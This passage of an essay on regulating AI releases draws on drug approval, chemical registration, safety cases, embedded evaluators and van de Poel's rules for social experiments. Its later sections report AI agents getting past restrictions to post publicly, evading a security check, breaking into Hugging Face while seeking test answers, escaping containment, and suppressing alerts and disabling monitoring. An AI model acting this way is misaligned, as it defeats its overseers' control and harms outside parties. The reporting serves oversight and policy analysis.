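The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by the 1962 drug law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and compared that with how many they did introduce. Introductions had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. He found little sign that the law had reduced the share of new drugs that were ineffective, and estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their spending on medicines.

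One argument is that FDA officials who want to avoid blame will demand too much evidence before approving a drug. If they approve a bad drug, the victims can be identified and their doctors know what happened. But people who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it might have saved them, so the officials will probably never hear from those harmed by the delay.

Critics of Peltzman's calculation pointed out that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and fell in other countries too, and that he gave a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough. A government review of medicines approved between 1938 and 1962 also counted against his view of ineffective drugs. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Still, when the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in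 1978, they found that research productivity had fallen in both countries but considerably more in the United States. Peltzman seems to have been right that the law slowed innovation, but he seems to have underestimated how much it benefited patients.

It is hard to count the deaths caused by releasing a drug too early or too late. William Wardell, an American pharmacologist who studied the "drug lag", the delay in new drugs reaching the United States compared with Britain, estimated that the heart drug practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA never approved it, and in the mid-1970s its British maker withdrew it from general use because it was damaging patients' eyes and abdomens. But other drugs of the same class later proved to prevent deaths after heart attacks, and Americans had waited for some of those too.

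Part of the delay came from the queue for review, which money can shorten. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA has reviewed drugs to deadlines. But in 2008, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his coauthors Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline had serious safety problems more often than others.

Those deadlines run to months, but AI evaluators can get much less time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. If 20 days are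 enough, the public would have lost very little by waiting the other 16, so Peltzman's objection is very weak against a delay that short, though it would be much stronger against a demand for years of trials.

### Chemicals: data before sale

The European Union asks less of chemical companies than the FDA asks of drug companies. Under REACH, a regulation in force since 2007, anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with data about its hazards. The article that requires this is titled "No data, no market". Larger volumes require more data, and from ten tonnes a year the company must also assess how people can use the substance safely. Companies that sell the same substance have to share data, which saves money and laboratory animals. For substances already on the market, companies had to meet registration deadlines between 2010 and 2018, starting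 with the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances. By the last deadline, they had registered more than 20,000 of these substances.

The United States had done the reverse in 1976, when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act and let some 62,000 existing chemicals stay on sale without testing. The Environmental Protection Agency could order tests, but it generally had to show first that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people came into contact with it, and then go through a rulemaking that took years. By 2005, it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000, according to the Government Accountability Office. Congress gave the agency stronger powers in 2016.

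It therefore matters a great deal who has to act when evidence is missing. An American manufacturer that ran no tests gave the agency few grounds for ordering any, so it was better off not knowing. Under REACH, the same manufacturer loses access to the European market. The two laws produced very different amounts of information about many of the same substances, although European and American chemists were equally capable of testing them.

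REACH makes companies submit files, but it does not guarantee that the files contain good evidence. The European Chemicals Agency checks only a fraction of them. Most of those it has examined lacked required information, although it picked some of them because they looked doubtful. Critics can also fairly say that many of these substances were harmless and that the money would have done more good elsewhere.

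For most substances, a company that registers the required data may start selling without waiting for approval, though the authorities can restrict the substance later. AI regulators could copy this rule more easily than drug licensing, because they could require a developer to publish specified evidence before release without anyone having to agree on a passing mark. That may be more realistic, since experts still disagree about what counts as a dangerous result in many areas of AI. The drawback is that a developer could publish alarming results and release the model anyway.

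### Does the drug analogy hold?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine what they call approval regulation, in which the state requires a minimum of experiments and makes a licence depend on the results. They conclude that it would suit AI badly if governments simply copied it from drug regulation, but they don't dismiss it for the most advanced models.

One difficulty is defining the product. A pill stays the same after approval, but developers update AI models, and customers retrain them, connect them to tools and build them into other products. It is unclear which of these changes should require a new trial. Because so many companies are involved, the one that ran the tests may not be the one that creates the danger.

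Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about AI. People may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone put probabilities on them, whereas drug trials measure a few outcomes chosen in advance, in patients with a known disease. Some AI risks can also spread beyond users. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, but a model that helps someone write self-copying malicious software harms people who have never used the model, and a trial limited to users will miss that harm.

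These are good reasons against a single licence with a single test, but weaker ones against the duty to investigate. A developer can still test for the harms it has listed, even if the list is incomplete. Carpenter and Ezell themselves expect that better evaluation methods and experience with other forms of AI regulation will solve some of the problems.

Another weakness of the popular version of the drug analogy is that it lets laboratories develop AI freely and checks it only at release. Such a check would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still in testing. Drug law has covered experiments as well as sales since 1962, partly because of those two million tablets. AI rules modelled on it would bring regulators into the laboratory much earlier than supporters of the analogy usually propose.

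### Safety cases

AI companies have begun to borrow from another tradition, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company has to explain why it believes the system is safe, give evidence for each part of its argument, and defend it, whereas with a checklist the regulator tells the company which tests to run. Safety cases suit AI fairly well, because nobody could write a complete checklist. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying one.

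The British offshore oil industry is a well-known example. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, an official inquiry recommended that each operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and the government made the regulator's acceptance of it a condition of operating.

A safety case can also become paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger. Like Clifford's shipowner, the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They left some 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved.

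In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for its training runs, and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each level of capability brings new complexity. Its guidelines cover three layers: training that makes models behave as intended, containment that limits what they can reach, and monitoring that catches what gets through. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Once a run's safety case is ready, another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, the run stops automatically, and if a new problem undermines the case, OpenAI must have a plan ready to pause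 every affected run.

The dissenting report directly addresses the Nimrod problem. The veto lets a single cautious leader stop a run, which makes it stronger than the arrangement in the Preparedness Framework, where leaders can reject cautious advice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a similar sequence for the whole life of a model, with one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before outsiders get it. The company said its new requirements slow its releases and it had held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model to meet its safety standards.

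However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas an oil operator has to persuade a regulator who gains nothing from the oil. OpenAI's guidelines do say that auditors should have enough access to check whether a case is valid, so a good deal depends on who the auditors are and what they get to see.

### Outsiders inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". This would go well beyond giving evaluators a few days with a finished model. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators could observe models during training, follow the decisions about them, talk to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

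Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, though it wants pooled or government money in the long run. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter on what "meaningfully independent" should mean. One of its conditions is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the companies it examines. Accenture seems to fail that condition because, as NPR points out, it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

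METR, which joined in October, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

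METR's independence has limits. It disclosed in one report that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. Such ties may be hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations.

METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (their internal design). The exclusion of architecture could matter a great deal. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 had been warning that new architectures might make models harder to understand and control. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Companies understandably fear leaks, but an assessor who can't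 see the architecture can't easily tell whether the researchers' warning is right.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether they have tried, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to |
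| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only, with a second assessment still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's publication terms are better than they appear in the table. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

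Critics accept that some of this work is useful but deny that it is what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She added that conversations with employees help assessors find their blind spots. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company approves individual members of the assessors' teams in many cases. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

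A larger gap, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic had given such checks as one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. They matter particularly for safety cases, since a case that relies on staff answering alarms quickly is worth little if they don't. METR had also asked for more. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether the developer's agents could do serious harm undetected, and how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the work it had agreed to was narrower than METR's proposal for assessing alignment.

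Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and thinks only a legal mandate would change this. In some ways Kelsey had less information than METR has at Anthropic, because she worked mostly from the manufacturer's paperwork. But the manufacturer could not sell thalidomide until she was satisfied, and none of the reported terms at Anthropic or OpenAI give an assessor that power over a model's release.

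## The case for staged release under the rules of an experiment

Even thorough testing leaves some uncertainty about a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter, so the company relies on evaluations and on observation in more limited settings. Researchers do not yet know how well these predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

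The first people exposed to a new model are therefore taking part in an experiment, whether or not anyone tells them so. The middle view in the dispute starts from this point. Medicine has long had rules about what researchers owe their subjects, and supporters of the middle view think developers should follow similar rules when they introduce something new. They agree with OpenAI that use can reveal what tests cannot, and with its critics that a developer must do all the testing it reasonably can before release. They also say much more than either side about the period when only a few people have the model.

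### Society as a laboratory

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger brought the idea into engineering ethics with their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), which described engineering as social experimentation. In 1994 Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made a similar argument in the article *Society as a Laboratory*. They wrote of "real-world experiments" and, according to van de Poel, were mainly concerned with how unpredictable the risks of new technologies are.

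The general notion goes back at least to the 1920s, when the American philosopher John Dewey called the formation of states an experimental process and sociologists in Chicago treated their city as a laboratory. One of them, Albion Small, remarked that laboratory scientists can arrange their own experiments, while social scientists "for the most part have our experiments arranged for us".

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have little experience of operating it. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental, but Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, was. The same technology can be experimental in one respect and familiar in another. People have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but they have hardly any experience of storing nuclear waste, which has to be kept safe for up to 10,000 years. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that answers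 questions may no longer be experimental, while an agent that is built on the same model and works alone for days still is.

A developer that calls a release an experiment commits to setting it up so that people learn from it, and to treating the people exposed as research subjects with claims against the researcher. Most new technologies reach the public without anyone accepting either commitment. A European expert group complained in 2007 that society's experimental state is "usually deleted from public view". OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 an experiment and ChatGPT a research preview, but these labels don't show that it met either commitment.

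### Van de Poel's conditions

Martin and Schinzinger proposed informed consent as the main rule for such experiments. Van de Poel doubts that a whole society can give it, so he looked for the wider principles behind it. He took four from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. He then went through three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, the Declaration of Helsinki, and the United States' Common Rule) and sorted each article under the principle that best explained it. Nearly every article fitted. He rewrote the requirements as 16 conditions for technology, where the people running an experiment often cannot identify everyone it affects and may not know what the risks are.

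Seven of the rules concern avoiding harm, and the first matters most for this dispute because it makes investigation a condition of release. Before a technology enters society, its makers must have exhausted the other reasonable means of learning about its risks, such as laboratory and field tests. The Nuremberg Code has a similar rule for experiments on people. For example, if a developer could find a fault by having an unreleased model answer past conversations, it must not leave the fault for users to find. But the word "reasonable" leaves room for argument about cost, and a company will probably call a test unreasonable sooner than the people at risk would.

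The makers must also contain risks as far as they reasonably can. Van de Poel asks for less than the Nuremberg Code, which rules out medical experiments that researchers have reason to think will kill or disable someone, because he thinks nobody can usually promise that an unfamiliar technology will avoid a particular kind of harm. His weaker standard is sensible for unforeseeable harms but too lenient for foreseeable ones. A developer with good evidence that its model would help someone build a weapon can foresee the harm, so it has no excuse for falling below the Code's standard.

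Monitoring is another of the seven, and van de Poel adds that it must respect privacy. The two requirements conflict for a hosted AI model, because the developer watches for harm by examining what people type.

He wants makers to scale up gradually, both to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. Suppose a model does something destructive in one session out of 10,000. A trial of 30,000 sessions has about a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once (1 − 0.9999 to the power of 30,000), and on average the fault will occur three times. If the developer instead releases the model at once to people who run ten million sessions a day, the fault will occur about 1,000 times on the first day. The small trial is nearly as likely to reveal the fault and does a tiny fraction of the damage.

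This calculation assumes that the trial resembles later use and that somebody notices the fault. The early users of an AI model are often staff, researchers and selected customers, who are not the people most likely to abuse it. A trouble-free trial among them is therefore good evidence about the risk of accidents, but only weak evidence about the risk of fraud.

Makers must be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. A developer can build the ability into its servers, but its willingness will depend on how much damage stopping would do. Van de Poel's other two conditions on harm deal with part of that damage. Makers should keep the set-up flexible, to avoid lock-in to one technology, and should avoid experiments that weaken society's resilience, as Wildavsky advised. If a hospital dismisses the staff who could do a job without the model, the developer can still switch the model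 off, but the hospital may be unable to cope.

To meet the principle of doing good, van de Poel requires only that people can reasonably expect some social benefit. He does not ask them to weigh benefits against risks, because that takes fairly accurate knowledge of both. A cost-benefit rule such as *pqH > c + d* requires estimates of the probability and size of the harm, and nobody has reliable estimates for an experimental technology. His condition avoids made-up numbers, but almost any product can meet it, so whether a release is acceptable depends mostly on the other conditions.

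He also asks for a clear division of responsibility for running, monitoring, evaluating and stopping the experiment. He expects this to be difficult, since engineers, companies and governments usually introduce a technology together, with no single experimenter in charge. A hosted AI model is a simpler case because one company trains it, chooses who gets access, keeps the records and can turn it off. That company has less excuse than most for leaving responsibility unclear.

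Respect for autonomy requires that the people exposed be informed, be able to influence the experiment and be able to withdraw from it, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. This approval replaces individual consent. Van de Poel recognizes that a majority could approve an experiment that sacrifices a few people, and he relies partly on the conditions of justice to prevent this.

Those conditions require a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and special care for the vulnerable. The makers can keep vulnerable people out of the experiment, give them extra protection, or make sure they particularly benefit. A developer might, for instance, exclude children from a trial or give them a more restricted model. The makers must also avoid irreversible harm where they can, and compensate people where it happens anyway. The Nuremberg Code contains nothing specific on justice. Van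 de Poel thinks this is partly because the code originated in wartime atrocities and partly because nobody has ever revised it.

Van de Poel treats his conditions as obligations that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, not as a checklist, and he expects people to revise them with experience. This flexibility makes the framework usable for very different technologies, but it also makes it easy for a company to claim that its circumstances are exceptional. In medicine, researchers have to persuade an ethics committee that an exception is justified. Van de Poel's nearest equivalent is approval by a democratic body, so a developer that skips this condition decides for itself how far the other 15 apply.

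### Testing on public roads

An early case involving a self-driving car showed that a company's experiments can harm people who have not joined them. In 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself in Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian named Elaine Herzberg. Uber had turned off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking while it tested its own software. That software detected Herzberg but did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and the distracted safety driver did not brake in time. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

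*Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) uses the case to argue for three rules borrowed from medicine. People should know they are subjects of an experiment and have a real chance to opt out. Testers should keep existing protections, as doctors in a trial may not normally withhold the best proven treatment. And companies should report harmful events, as drug makers do.

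The rule about existing protections is the most useful addition to van de Poel's list. He includes the equivalent medical requirement in his general condition about fair distribution, where a company could easily overlook it. Millar and Heppner make it specific enough to apply to a single engineering decision. Uber said it had disabled the Volvo system to reduce erratic driving, which would not have justified the decision under Millar and Heppner's rule. An executive at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety thought the system might have prevented the death, although nobody can be sure.

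Their reporting rule could also be used to determine when an experiment ends. An industry could agree in advance how much harm is too much and stop testing when reported harm passes that limit. Without a limit, a test can continue indefinitely. Tesla has for years labelled automated driving features "beta", or unfinished, while customers used them on public roads. A tally that Millar and Heppner cite links the company's systems to 736 crashes since 2019, with 17 deaths. The tally does not show how many crashes the software caused or prevented, but it is hard to see what result would have led Tesla to end the trial.

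Both authors limit their rules to technologies that pose significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing. Neither wants randomised trials for every AI product, or heavy testing requirements for every developer. This limit makes the rules easy enough to adopt widely. On their own, though, they would let a company expose the public to a risk it could have found in a laboratory, a practice that Van de Poel's first condition prohibits.

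### OpenAI's long-horizon model

The model that OpenAI's staff tried out in 2026 is a good case for these rules because OpenAI described both the failures and its response in some detail. The company had announced in May that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When the model ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user.

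In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit work publicly, getting past restrictions that OpenAI had set up to block outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another firm was testing on the same contest.

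In a different task, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and deliberately avoided a security check in the process. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so controls that checked one action at a time were liable to miss the purpose of the whole sequence. After pausing access, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and enabled its new monitor to pause a task. OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

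The table compares what OpenAI reported with the conditions that matter most here.

| Condition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | OpenAI had designed its evaluations for shorter tasks; longer tests in a sealed environment could probably have found the same persistence | Doubtful |
| Containment | The model reached a public project | No |
| Monitoring | OpenAI noticed the failures, but its controls looked at single actions | Partly, and better afterwards |
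| Gradual scaling | Only staff had access, and OpenAI restored it in limited form | Yes |
| Ability and willingness to stop | OpenAI paused use and changed the safeguards before resuming | Yes |
| Informing people and getting approval | OpenAI mentions no outside approval, and published its account several weeks after access resumed | No |
| Protecting the vulnerable | The public did not have access | Little at stake |
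| Repair | OpenAI closed the contest entry but could not take back the idea | Only partly, though the harm was slight |

OpenAI responded well after things went wrong, but it had been less careful beforehand. The contest entry did little damage and may even have helped the other entrants. The incident still matters because a model in a supposedly restricted test acted on the outside world against instructions, and the next action might have been worse.

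The rerun is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because OpenAI chose situations in which it already knew what the model had done wrong, and the model did not always repeat the mistake. OpenAI also found that when a model improved on evaluations built from real incidents, it behaved more safely in later use. This finding is more persuasive. It describes the kind of learning van de Poel hopes for, although only OpenAI has reported it so far.

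### Who gets the model first

Staged release becomes more complicated when people outside the company take part. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company instead gave access to a limited group, including large technology firms and organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before others had similar tools.

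Anthropic was therefore limiting the kind of user as well as the number. This restriction satisfies several of van de Poel's conditions. The early users had a lot to gain, since attackers would otherwise have gone after their systems, and everyone who runs the repaired software benefits too. But Anthropic chose the participants, and a company outside the group could not search its own code with the same model. The trial was also bound to produce more evidence about defence than attack, because the participants had no wish to break into anything.

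OpenAI changes its controls as a model moves from research to staff use to public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November account, OpenAI keeps frontier models away from the live internet during training. When staff start using a model, they can give it access to more of the internet, internal messages and code, and company infrastructure. The company acknowledges that this access raises the risk, and it relies more on the model's own alignment and on real-time monitoring. After public release, OpenAI must also deal with large-scale misuse.

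OpenAI has applied this approach even at some disadvantage to itself. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. Accepting that delay in a close race with Anthropic is reasonable evidence that OpenAI is willing to stop a release. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could see what result would have led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.2 as well.

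By the end of November the company wanted to increase capability in steps too. It proposed requiring every leading developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна, 2026). For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. A common rule would also protect cautious companies from losing business to reckless ones. The proposal usefully extends van de Poel's idea, since a developer that adds users slowly may still be making its models more powerful quickly.

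### Harm before release

The argument for stages assumes that a model endangers fewer people early on than it will later. Several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on this. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test in which Hugging Face had no part. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to an aircraft on a test flight falling on "people who weren't even passengers" in an interview for Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

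Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agent took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They believe it was looking for answers to the test. The only customer content it opened was five datasets whose names suggested a link to such tests, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' public models or data. The damage could easily have been worse, since the agent was active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days.

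California sued OpenAI over its testing on 16 November. The complaint also describes incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. It says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and had made 27 of these incidents public. Most of the incidents may not have been successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

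Anthropic had this problem too. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* pointed to Anthropic's earlier disclosure that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies.

An early stage can be more dangerous than a later one because developers often test a model without the safeguards its public version will have, to find out the most it can do. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running without their usual protections because OpenAI expected them to stay inside the test environment. That left the environment as almost the only protection for everyone else. Uber similarly turned off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but OpenAI had a good reason to test without safeguards and believed its test environment was enclosed.

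A model can also be dangerous when only insiders use it. Transformer points out that a malicious employee could use an unrestricted model against others, and that a model used to write a laboratory's code could corrupt the research meant to make its successors safe.

The incidents are evidence against a version of staged release that measures danger by the number of users. That measure works fairly well for a model that only answers questions. For an agent, the number of systems it can reach matters more, and one agent with an internet connection can reach many organisations even if it has no users. The rules of an experiment must therefore apply from laboratory testing onward. A developer should treat any test with a possible route to the internet as a test that involves outsiders, and should meet the conditions on containment, monitoring and stopping before starting it.

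OpenAI has moved towards this approach in several steps, most of them after something had gone wrong. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it halted research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and its main training runs, and had not covered every use of models with tools. The company extended the monitoring and strengthened the isolation of its test environments.

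On 20 September a model in training nevertheless got out of containment and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. When it resumed training in October, it cut off internet access entirely. By then, its own red-teaming agents had found weaknesses in almost every connection it had left open after July.

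OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, IT之家 reports, but most of the delay may come before that order. Under the rules that OpenAI published in August, the monitoring system aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could do a lot before anyone ordered a halt. Monitoring can also fail altogether. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

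The dispute over the 80 incidents shows why Millar and Heppner want companies to report harmful events more fully. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Outsiders cannot easily learn more from OpenAI's staff. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors have to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

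In a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI also objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is a poor defence of the tests, because any laboratory that knew of the danger should have contained it before testing.

The lawsuit seeks changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and the surrender of profits from the conduct it describes. Under Van de Poel's last condition, by contrast, whoever runs an experiment should repair the harm it does or compensate those harmed. Researchers in a medical trial know who their subjects are, but OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a subject and could not have agreed with it in advance about who would pay if the test went wrong.

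## How much can be found out before release

Van de Poel wants developers to exhaust the other reasonable ways of learning about a model's risks before they release it. How much this would leave for the public to discover depends on what tests can find, and that depends partly on how many the developer runs. Suppose a developer runs *n* test conversations and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. That chance drops below 5% once *p* is higher than about 3/*n*, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

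After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures a day at a billion conversations a day. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10 million takes 30 million conversations without a failure, and would still allow 100 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test doesn't prove that.

Makers of driverless cars have the same problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. More demanding comparisons can require hundreds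 of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, they also warned that it may be impossible to establish the cars' reliability with certainty before the public uses them.

AI developers can run millions of short conversations in parallel. This advantage shrinks for agents, because 30 million tasks that take a day each add up to about 82,000 years of running time. Developers also mostly leave checking the results to other AI models. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper that Anthropic published in November 2026 on the weaknesses of such tests. For instance, an AI grader may pass an answer that contains dangerous information because it also includes a warning. If a grader misses half of all failures, finding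 none in *n* conversations only shows that the failure rate is below 6/*n*.

A developer can't work out from the arithmetic how low the rate should be. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that none of the major AI laws and frameworks puts a number on acceptable risk either. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Aircraft makers can't show this with test flights, which would have to total three billion hours. They instead analyse each part, add backups and trace software back to written requirements, but nobody can yet analyse a large language model part by part in this way.

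Levy and Perl propose that a regulator set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to, and that developers then use statistical tests to show that their models meet it. That would at least let outsiders check a claim that a model is "safe enough". However, the method covers accidental failures but not deliberate attacks, which is a serious omission for a model that fraudsters will use.

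### Tests that don't resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A team that tests a model on 10,000 prompts generated from 50 templates learns about 50 situations in great detail, but it can't treat the prompts as 10,000 independent trials.

Tests also tend to cover too little, because developers write them for the harms they have thought of, and often in a form that is easy to score. Kumari gives an example from Anthropic's paper in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but the conversation as a whole is preparation for a romance scam, which a test that scores one answer at a time will miss. A test that only counts refusals can even reward bad behaviour, since a model that refuses to discuss suicide at all gets a perfect score even though it gives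 no help to people who need it.

Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after minor wording changes that left the meaning the same. A developer that tests one wording therefore learns less about the others than it might assume.

Even a broad set of prompts can mislead if it is unrepresentative. OpenAI's standard safety tests include Challenging Prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. They are good for checking whether a known weakness remains, but poor for estimating how often it will appear. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared results on these tests with what happened after release. The rate of forbidden sexual content on the relevant prompts fell from 6.6% for GPT-5.1 to 3.9% for its successor,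 GPT-5.2, but in real use it rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

### Models that recognise a test

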